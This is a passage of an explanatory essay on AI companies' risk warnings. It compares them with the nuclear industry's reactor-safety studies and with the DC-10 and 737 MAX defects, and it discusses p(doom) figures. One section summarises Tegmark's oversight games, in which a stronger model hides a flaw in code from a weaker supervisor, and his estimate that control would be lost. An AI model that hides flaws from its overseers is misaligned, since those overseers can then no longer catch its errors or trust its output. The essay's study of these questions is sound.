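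Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers is not generally enough to protect a naive listener, though it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, and Altman has accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. But both companies gain if investors think frontier AI is extraordinarily powerful, so their rivalry won't necessarily expose an exaggeration that suits them both. Investors in small start-ups have more reason to expose it, but they can't see what happens inside the large laboratories.

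### Choosing between experts

Non-specialists also have to choose between scientists who disagree, such as Hinton and LeCun. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a non-specialist can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

A layperson who can't judge a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for giving up the problem as Goldman framed it.

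Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were wrong, since companies might have funded trials of more promising drugs. Goldman worries even more about a bias that affects a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. Outsiders will find such a bias hard to detect, because the other experts they might consult share it.

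Goldman considers track records possibly the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the specialist was right. People will be able to check forecasts about AI's abilities in the same way, including OpenAI's forecast of recursive self-improvement by March 2028. But nobody could check a forecast of extinction in time for the result to be useful. An expert who has been right about how capable AI would become has therefore earned some trust on that subject, but less on whether people will lose control of it.

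Agreement is where people are most likely to overestimate the evidence. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show why. If experts A and B both warn, the combined ratio is:

[P(A warns | danger) ÷ P(A warns | no danger)] × [P(B warns | A warns, danger) ÷ P(B warns | A warns, no danger)]

P means probability, and whatever follows the vertical bar is assumed to be true. If each expert's warning has a ratio of 5 and they reached their views independently, the combined ratio is 25, and an estimate of 10% rises to about 74%. If B repeats whatever A says, the second bracket equals 1 and the estimate stays at the 36% that A's warning alone produces, however many people like B there are. Most real cases fall in between. Suppose B listens to A but thinks for herself, and agrees with A's warning with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. The two warnings together then raise the estimate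 from 10% to about 45%. The more than 1,100 AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter are probably closer to this case than to full independence.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for caution about the principle is that people may choose whom to follow with some care. A researcher who adopted Hinton's fear of AI may have trusted him because he had been right about neural networks. That choice is a small piece of evidence about Hinton, though it adds far less than a separate investigation would.

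### One warning, several audiences

A single post on X reaches investors, regulators, customers and possible recruits at once, so a warning can affect the company in several ways, while the worked example assumes only one. In a report on Claude Mythos, TPI Media Group noted that awe at the technology helps Anthropic's business and would make the company more attractive to investors if it sold shares. Warnings may also attract recruits who care about safety. But regulators may respond with expensive rules, and cautious customers may go elsewhere.

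Whether a warning is in a company's interest depends on the sum of these effects. If a warning brought in $2 billion from investors but led to rules that cost the company $3 billion, the company would be worse off, and critics who counted only the investment would miss this. Defenders can make the opposite mistake by citing one angry senator as proof that a warning hurt the company. The total may also differ among people at the same company, since a safety researcher with few shares has less to gain from investors than the chief executive does.

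### A checklist for warnings

- What would the warning have cost someone who didn't believe it? Signing a one-sentence statement cost executives little in 2023, whereas Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested.
- How specific is it? Amodei gave his botnet scenario a period of 6 to 12 months and a rough amount of damage, so events could prove him wrong. A warning that AI "could go very wrong" is compatible with almost any future.
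- Can outsiders check it? They can examine a break-out if the company publishes the records or the victim confirms what happened, but they can't examine a researcher's private impressions.
- Do people who reached their views independently agree, and do they have different interests? A warning from a second AI company adds something, but one from a scientist who ran separate tests and has no stake in AI adds much more.

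## What the nuclear industry said about its own dangers

In the 1950s, American reactor companies told Congress that an accident at one of their plants might do more damage than they and their insurers could pay for. They also called such an accident extremely unlikely, so AlgorithmWatch is right that the industry played down the risk. But the companies admitted the danger and used it to get something they wanted from the government.

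### A disaster too big to insure

From 1954, private companies could own reactors in the United States, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. *Controlling the Atom*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes how the companies soon raised the question of insurance. In 1955 C. G. Suits, General Electric's director of research, testified about an "extremely improbable but not entirely negligible accident" that the industry had tried and failed to insure against.

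The Atomic Energy Commission gave ten insurance executives security clearances so they could judge the risk themselves. The executives reported that the potential for catastrophe, though remote, was more serious than anything else known in industry. Insurers eventually formed pools that offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry.

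The companies thought this was far too little. The president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, said the company would build its reactor but not fuel it until somebody solved the problem. In March 1957 Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that without legislation his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

The companies mainly wanted the government to cover whatever their insurers would not, and the AEC favoured doing so without limit. The cap on the companies' liability came from Congress, where a committee's staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed that September, provided this sum in government cover on top of the private insurance and limited the companies' liability to the total.

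General Electric had written into all its civilian nuclear contracts that work would stop if it couldn't get protection. This is a good example of tying hands, and it suggests that the company took the risk seriously. Congressman Chet Holifield complained that companies which had built up "a great propaganda drive" for private nuclear power were "suddenly becoming a little coy". Their warning was probably sincere, and later accidents showed that it was true. It also won the industry government protection at little cost.

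The companies spoke most frankly in private. At a closed seminar with legislators, insurers and officials in March 1956, they said that nobody could calculate a realistic limit to the damage from an accident. What they told the public differed only in emphasis. *Containing the Atom*, a later history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds that supporters of nuclear power "frequently and publicly" acknowledged that a catastrophe was possible. These supporters insisted that the chance was remote, although they didn't know how remote.

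### The study the AEC published and the one it did not

At Congress's request, the AEC had Brookhaven National Laboratory study how bad a reactor accident could be. WASH-740, published in March 1957, described a worst case in which a reactor about 30 miles from a major city released half its radioactive fission products in unfavourable weather. The accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause up to $7 billion in property damage, more than 12 times the compensation that the Price-Anderson Act would provide.

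The Brookhaven scientists asked reactor experts how likely a major release was. Some refused to give a number because it would suggest more knowledge than anyone had. Others put the chance between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each reactor, a ten-thousandfold range. The scientists warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". They still used the most pessimistic one to calculate that a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident would be one in 50 million, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident.

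WASH-740 barely affected the vote on Price-Anderson, but it kept causing problems for the AEC. Time magazine later judged that the report's example of a disaster had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

The AEC was less open about the next study. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how it handled an update that Congress requested in 1964. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences of an accident were worse: up to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC hoped that a low probability would put these figures in context, and hired a contractor to calculate one. From the little operating data available, the contractor could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years,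 which could mean two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. A second method gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The AEC's staff thought the estimates useless. The AEC didn't release the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

The AEC was a government agency, but the companies also became more reassuring once candour might cost them money. In the late 1960s the AEC's advisers worried about a reactor failing to shut down when something went wrong. General Electric put the odds of such an accident below one in 400 trillion, while independent experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities". The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, had released a study in 1956 arguing that the government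 should help to cover the cost of a catastrophe. It later opposed research into extreme accidents, saying that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

What the nuclear industry said about the danger depended partly on its interests. It acknowledged that a catastrophe was possible when it wanted insurance, but dismissed the possibility when regulators considered making it prepare for one. Critics suspect AI companies of a similar inconsistency.

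### How engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown

Engineers needed a better method than polling experts, so they used probabilistic risk assessment. They work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and draw these as a "fault tree". They multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must all happen, and add the probabilities of rare events when any one of them would be enough.

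Suppose a reactor has a 0.05 probability of losing grid power each year. It has two backup generators, each with a 0.02 chance of failing, and if both fail there is a 0.1 chance that nobody restores power in time to prevent a meltdown. The table starts with these invented figures, then adds two risks an engineer might have forgotten. One is a manufacturing defect that has a 0.002 chance of disabling both generators at once. The other is a flood, with a probability of 0.001 a year, that cuts off the grid, submerges the generators and causes a meltdown.

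| What the engineer includes | Calculation | Yearly chance of a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| The shared defect as well | 0.05 × (0.0004 + 0.002) × 0.1 | About 1 in 83,000 |
| The flood as well | 0.000012 + 0.001 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The first answer is wrong by a factor of about 500 because the tree is missing a branch, not because of bad arithmetic or bad data about generators. Two generators provide much less protection than they seem to if one event can disable both.

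### The Rasmussen study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to apply this method to whole reactors. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740, according to Wellock. Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, didn't want Rasmussen to study the consequences of an accident until he had convincing estimates of its probability. "If it shows just one human life, I'm against it," Ramey said. He relented in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough early estimate that the chance of a serious accident was one in a million.

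Rasmussen's team then calculated the chance of an accident. Their 1974 draft, known as WASH-1400, put it at one in 17,000, about 60 times the earlier estimate. Small leaks, human errors and shared causes of failure contributed more to the risk than the dramatic breakdowns that regulators had focused on. The study, which the AEC had commissioned largely to reassure people, produced some of the best evidence that the experts had been too confident.

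The summary for a wider audience was more reassuring. In it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. This compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with the highly uncertain risks of nuclear accidents. Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, and in 1977 the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study.

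Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but not of the confidence placed in its results. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group couldn't say whether Rasmussen had set the risk too high or too low, but was sure he had "greatly understated the uncertainty". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that Rasmussen's figure was most likely 12 times too high, and the range of error 13 times too narrow. On 18 January 1979, in *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report (WASH-1400)*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

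Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. Rasmussen's team had singled out this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. Critics were right to distrust the study's overall number, but regulators should have studied its list of likely accidents more closely.

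President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded that, after years without harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe had grown into a conviction. It also found that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977. Early in 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned colleagues that if operators reacted the same way at full power, they might damage the core. The company didn't pass the warning on to the plants in time. The failure seems to have come from muddle and complacency rather than deceit, so an outsider who looked only for lies would have missed it.

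### Fukushima and the safety myth

Japanese utilities and officials encouraged the belief that a severe nuclear accident could not happen in Japan, which critics call the "safety myth". On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), said nobody could have prepared for such a wave.

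In October 2012 a task force led by TEPCO's president took that back, acknowledging in *Fundamental Policy for the Reform of TEPCO Nuclear Power Organization* (TEPCO, 2012) that the company could have taken precautions. Its staff had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres and thought this cautious, because they believed the highest on record was 3.1 metres. A trial calculation had produced 15.7 metres, close to the height of the wave that came. But TEPCO's risk committee had discussed tsunamis only as a threat to the company's licences. TEPCO had added no measures against severe accidents since 2002.

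The task force listed several fears behind this inaction:

- Admitting that the measures were necessary might expose TEPCO to lawsuits.
- New measures might make people near its plants think that the existing ones were unsafe, and encourage the anti-nuclear movement.
- The authorities might shut the plants until the work was finished, or as soon as they saw the studies of tsunami risk.

TEPCO had told people that its plants were safe, so it couldn't make them safer without seeming to contradict itself. In another report that December, the task force said the company had been obsessed with fixing minor problems to improve its operating record, according to Claims Journal (2012).

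There is little reason to doubt TEPCO's admission because, as DW pointed out, panels set up by the government and the legislature had already found that the company knew of the risks. The admission may have been good publicity, since the same document described improved safety measures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another large TEPCO plant. But it could also help people who were suing the company.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that describes Japan's approach before the Fukushima accident as "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues fear that AI companies could repeat it with powerful models that they use only internally, where regulators can't see them. An AI company that openly warns about future systems has avoided part of TEPCO's trap, but it could still fall into the rest if it assures customers that its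 present models are safe and then discovers that they need an expensive repair.

### Accident limits and p(doom)

Regulators eventually turned these calculations into limits. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares how different industries decide what risk is acceptable. The table combines its findings with the usual standard for airliners.

| Field | What the limit applies to | Limit |
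|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Damage to a reactor's core | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Nuclear power, United States | A large release of radioactivity | Below 1 in 1 million per reactor per year |
| Nuclear power, France | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Nuclear power, Britain | All hazards at a plant | Operators reduce risk until going further would cost disproportionately much |
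| Food, United States | Pesticides and other chemicals | A maximum residue or daily intake for each |
| Airliners | Failure of a system that would cause a catastrophe | About 1 in 1 billion per hour of flight |
| Advanced AI | Dangerous capabilities | Mostly loose conditions that companies set for themselves |

If 100 American reactors ran at the core-damage limit for ten years, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 10%. That happens to be the figure Hubinger gave for AI killing everyone within a decade, but the outcomes are hardly comparable, since a damaged core may harm nobody outside the plant. The chance of a large release from the same reactors would be about 0.1%.

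P(doom) figures are also harder to dispute because they are judgements. An engineer who disagrees with a core-damage frequency can challenge a pump's failure rate or point to a flood the analysis left out, but someone who disagrees with a p(doom) of 10% usually has nothing so specific to correct. The closest nuclear equivalent is the 1957 poll of experts, whose answers ranged so widely that they could have been used to support almost any policy.

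Calculated frequencies can be badly wrong too. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,000 years combined, and five had suffered major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 years of operation, whereas Rasmussen had estimated one per 17,000. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen studied two American designs and a single tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. Still, the nuclear industry could discover its error by counting accidents, and estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be checked that way.

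### Compton's calculation

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists had to consider whether the explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that burned up the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. He said the calculated figure was slightly lower.

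The physics was more reassuring than this figure suggests. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that nuclear reactions in hot air would release with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, so the reactions would die out. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem during the war, later insisted that there had never been a real chance of igniting the atmosphere.

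In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposed that before building a superintelligence, AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. In a first attempt, he and three students had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games, including one in which the stronger model hid a flaw in computer code. They then calculated how well a chain of supervisors would do, each overseeing a slightly more capable system. With a gap in ability like that between two chess players when the better one wins about ten games in eleven, supervision would succeed 52% of the time in the easiest game and 9% in the hardest. Tegmark put the constant above 90%.

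The games are useful experiments, but this figure isn't comparable to Compton's. Konopinski and his colleagues could rely on laws of physics that apply to all air, whereas nobody knows whether the games predict how people would control a superintelligence. Tegmark also leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Even nuclear physicists sometimes missed something, as in 1954, when the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

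Still, Tegmark's proposal would make companies write down the assumptions behind their confidence, and outsiders could then challenge those assumptions one by one, as Lewis's group did with Rasmussen's. It would also make companies state what risk they consider acceptable. Anthropic is still building AI, though Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

### Nuclear comparisons without nuclear regulation

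Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked on nuclear systems and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI companies use the nuclear comparison selectively. In a 2023 article, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, she argued that they make it to convey AI's power and danger, but resist the kind of regulation that nuclear operators accept. An operator must show that a plant is safe before running it, including with evidence about individual components. She argued that AI companies prefer to talk about hypothetical future systems while releasing current ones that could never meet such a standard.

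Khlaaf's charge was stronger in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, and Amodei wants a regulator like the one that can ground unsafe aircraft. But asking for a regulator is much easier than accepting the burden of proof that a reactor operator carries, and Khlaaf could fairly reply that the companies have not yet accepted that burden.

Defenders of the companies can also say that nuclear rules would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to produce such evidence for AI. Khlaaf could answer that a reactor without evidence of safety doesn't get a licence either. That is true today, but it wasn't when the nuclear industry was as young as AI is. The 1954 law limited the AEC to the minimum regulation of early reactors that public safety allowed. Two years later C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired its committee on reactor safety, told Congress that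 there were "no standards by which we can judge reactors" and that safety depended on careful design, operation and maintenance, and "a good deal of luck". According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians, officials judged each reactor individually because designs were changing too fast for general rules. AI regulators could start the same way, though the nuclear example shows how much danger people may tolerate while they wait for better standards.

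Nuclear power also differs from AI in how much harm it could do. WASH-740 started from a rough estimate of how much radioactive material a reactor contained, and that amount limited the harm an accident could cause. Even the worst case in later work was a local disaster that the rest of the country would survive. Insurers could cover part of the damage, and Congress could promise to help with the rest. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for an AI system, and if one caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. Kierans and colleagues think civilian nuclear power is still the most direct parallel for AI liability, but they note that Price-Anderson limits what companies pay, not the damage an accident can do.

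Reactors are also large, slow to build and easy to find, so one agency can license every plant in a country and inspect it for decades. Even so, the Atomic Energy Commission found it hard to promote the industry and regulate it at the same time. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a new agency that had no duty to promote nuclear power. Behrens and Özcan compared the industries and found that AI developers still mostly regulated themselves.

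## What aircraft makers said about known defects

A manufacturer's statements about a particular defect reveal more than its admission that aircraft sometimes crash, which every passenger already knows. People who worked on the DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX saw a dangerous weakness in each aircraft well before it killed anyone, and their companies didn't pass on everything they knew.

### The DC-10 cargo door

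The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-bodied airliner, had cargo doors that opened outwards. If the latches didn't close fully, air pressure could blow a door off in flight. The cargo hold would then lose pressure, and the cabin floor above it, which had too few vents, would buckle. The cables that controlled the tail ran beneath that floor. A door blew off in a ground test in 1970, before the DC-10 had carried any passengers. Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about it, and the agency ordered a correction, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

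On 12 June 1972 another door blew off, near Windsor, Ontario, on an American Airlines flight with 67 people aboard. Part of the floor collapsed and the captain, Bryce McCormick, lost the use of the rudder. He had worried about losing his controls and had practised in a simulator controlling a DC-10 with engine thrust, so he could land the plane, and everyone survived. Air & Space's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* reports that McDonnell Douglas called the blowout an isolated incident.

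Within a month the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA make it impossible to close the door's handle unless the locking pins were in place, and that it protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure. The FAA drafted an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey. But the FAA's administrator and the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division agreed that the company would instead issue service bulletins, which only recommend a repair.

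Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage. On 27 June he wrote a memo to his superior that called the company's repairs band-aids. He warned that cargo doors would come open at some point in the next twenty years, and wrote, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the aircraft." His managers didn't dispute the facts, but they worried that Convair might have to pay for the changes if it raised the matter. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), they decided that McDonnell Douglas must already know about the problem, and didn't pass the warning on.

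Applegate began his memo with Convair's possible legal liability, so his warning served his employer's interests, but it was also sincere and correct. He gave no probability of a crash, but he named the parts that would fail and explained how one failure would lead to the next, so any engineer could have checked his reasoning.

On 3 March 1974, just under 21 months after the Windsor blowout, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door soon after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the cables broke, and all 346 people aboard died. According to McDonnell Douglas's records, the company had fitted a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the door's handle shut, and three inspectors had signed for the work. But the plate was missing, and the head of the Douglas division told Congress that he couldn't explain why (Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*). The FAA made the door repairs compulsory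 within four days of the crash.

An earlier order might not have saved the aircraft. The FAA points out in its own account of the accident that the false records would have made the aircraft appear to comply. This argument is fair for the plate but weaker for the floor, because adequate vents could have kept the cables intact even after the door came off. French investigators found that nobody had carried out the measures proposed after Windsor to limit the effects of decompression.

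Even after the Paris crash, the FAA didn't review the cargo doors on other airliners. It did so only after a Boeing 747 lost a door near Honolulu in 1989 and nine passengers were swept out. A similar door had come open on another 747 two years earlier, and the NTSB blamed Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

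People at Boeing saw the danger early. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked whether one failed sensor could make the system malfunction. Boeing kept the design and assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds, although most would not know MCAS existed.

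Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for training believed that MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing had extended it to much lower speeds. That November Forkner noticed this in a simulator and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He didn't correct the officials, and the FAA omitted MCAS from its report on what pilots needed to learn.

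On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure, and within two weeks it told airlines about MCAS. In public it maintained that the MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown. Boeing would probably have said this whether or not the aircraft had a fatal flaw, so passengers learned almost nothing from it.

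In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 of every 100 crews responded correctly. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

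*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff. It blames production pressure, faulty assumptions and a "culture of concealment", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). It also criticises the FAA's practice of letting Boeing employees do some of its certification work, and Boeing's influence over the agency.

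### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and made a deal to avoid prosecution. Forkner was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

A panel blew out of another MAX in January 2024, and that May prosecutors said Boeing had broken the deal by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed not to prosecute Boeing. The company would pay or invest $1.1 billion and, as Fortune (2025) reported, choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he thought he had no authority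 to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The victims' families challenged both agreements and lost in the Fifth Circuit on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In April they asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Ryan, whose husband died in the Ethiopian crash, also sued for damages. At the trial in August she heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in open court for the first time (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). A jury awarded the family $29 million. By September a separate fund of $444.5 million was ready to start paying the estates of all 346 people killed in the two crashes.

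Concealment therefore cost Boeing far more than simulator training would have. But the savings were immediate and certain. The penalties came years later, and only because aircraft had crashed, so employees deciding in 2016 whether to speak up had little reason to think about a court case in 2026.

### How aviation made it safer to speak

A crash in December 1974 led to a better way of collecting warnings. A TWA airliner flew into a Virginia hillside after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and 92 people died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

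NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and still runs it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in confidential reports, which NASA shares only after removing the names. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It is therefore usually safer for pilots to report a mistake than to keep quiet about it.

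Pilots could also use the system to complain about the MAX. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a captain reported that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The MAX kept flying, and the report attracted wide attention only after the second crash. NASA warns that people choose whether to report, so the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

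Independent investigation makes silence less useful, because a company that hides a defect has to expect that investigators will find it in the wreckage or the flight recorder. The NTSB's *Explosive Decompression* (1992), on the 747 that lost its door near Honolulu, describes the board's role as determining the probable causes of accidents and evaluating how well government agencies protect safety. American law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight them. But the board can't order anyone to act. According to Time, the board said in 1974 that only about half of the design changes it recommended became directives.

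James Higgins explains in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, unions and government formed in 1997, agreed to share their data and not to compete on safety. An airline can therefore admit to a run of dangerous landings without its rivals using that to win customers. Analysts study routine flights as well as accidents, and can notice, for example, that aircraft are approaching a certain runway too fast before one of them crashes.

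The team reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Its work wasn't the only cause, since better collision and terrain warnings spread through the fleet over the same period. Shared data also helps only if somebody acts on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of more than 15,000 times in about three years that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport.

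These arrangements protect pilots and airlines better than they protect manufacturers' engineers, who may know about a defect before the aircraft carries passengers. In 2020, after the MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS and extended whistleblower protection to their employees.

### One catastrophic failure per billion hours

Regulators require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a chance of less than about one in a billion per hour of flight. After the Paris crash, the FAA applied this standard to cargo doors opening by accident.

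The number came from accident records and a guess. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million hours from operational and technical causes, and failures in the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from such failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

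1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

European guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. Test flights can't confirm that a new design meets the target, because a thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need 114 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers have to rely on component tests and on calculations like those used for nuclear reactors.

Those calculations depend on what the engineers assume. Boeing expected pilots to react in time to a false activation of MCAS, so it didn't classify one as catastrophic, and the limit of one per billion flight hours didn't apply. The FAA's later estimate of 15 crashes was for a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew 75,000 hours in its life, that would be about 42 crashes per billion hours from this one cause, or roughly 40 times the limit.

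### The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of the New York Times whether they would board a plane if half its engineers said it had a 10% chance of crashing. The Axios version, in which Boeing's head of safety makes the announcement, derives from that question.

The comparison is right about what risks people accept. The design target for an aircraft allows all its systems together about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on a ten-hour flight. A 10% risk would be 100,000 times that target. Passengers can also refuse to board, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

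But a p(doom) figure usually covers years, not a single flight. Hubinger's is for a decade, which contains about 88,000 hours. Spread evenly, a 10% risk looks like this beside the aviation figures:

| Risk | Chance per hour |
|---|---|
| Limit for one catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in 1 billion |
| Allowance for all such failures together | 1 in 10 million |
| Serious accidents in the records behind the target | About 1 in 1 million |
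| Human extinction, at 10% over ten years | About 1 in 880,000 |

So per hour of exposure, Hubinger's figure is close to the accident rate that airline passengers once tolerated. That isn't reassuring, because passengers are in the air for only a few hours and a crash kills only the people aboard, while everyone would be exposed to the risk from AI for every hour of the decade. But "one in ten" does sound even more reckless when people imagine it as the risk of one trip.

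The comparison is most misleading about where the number comes from. Listeners would assume that Boeing's engineers had found a specific fault and calculated its effects, whereas a p(doom) of 10% can, as Axios notes, be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That uncertainty would still be a good reason not to board, since regulators don't treat an unknown risk as a reason to let passengers fly. But AI may have no equivalent of a faulty door or sensor to repair. A warning like Applegate's, which gave no percentage but described a mechanism that others could check, would be more useful than a more precise p(doom).

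### What AI incident reports would need

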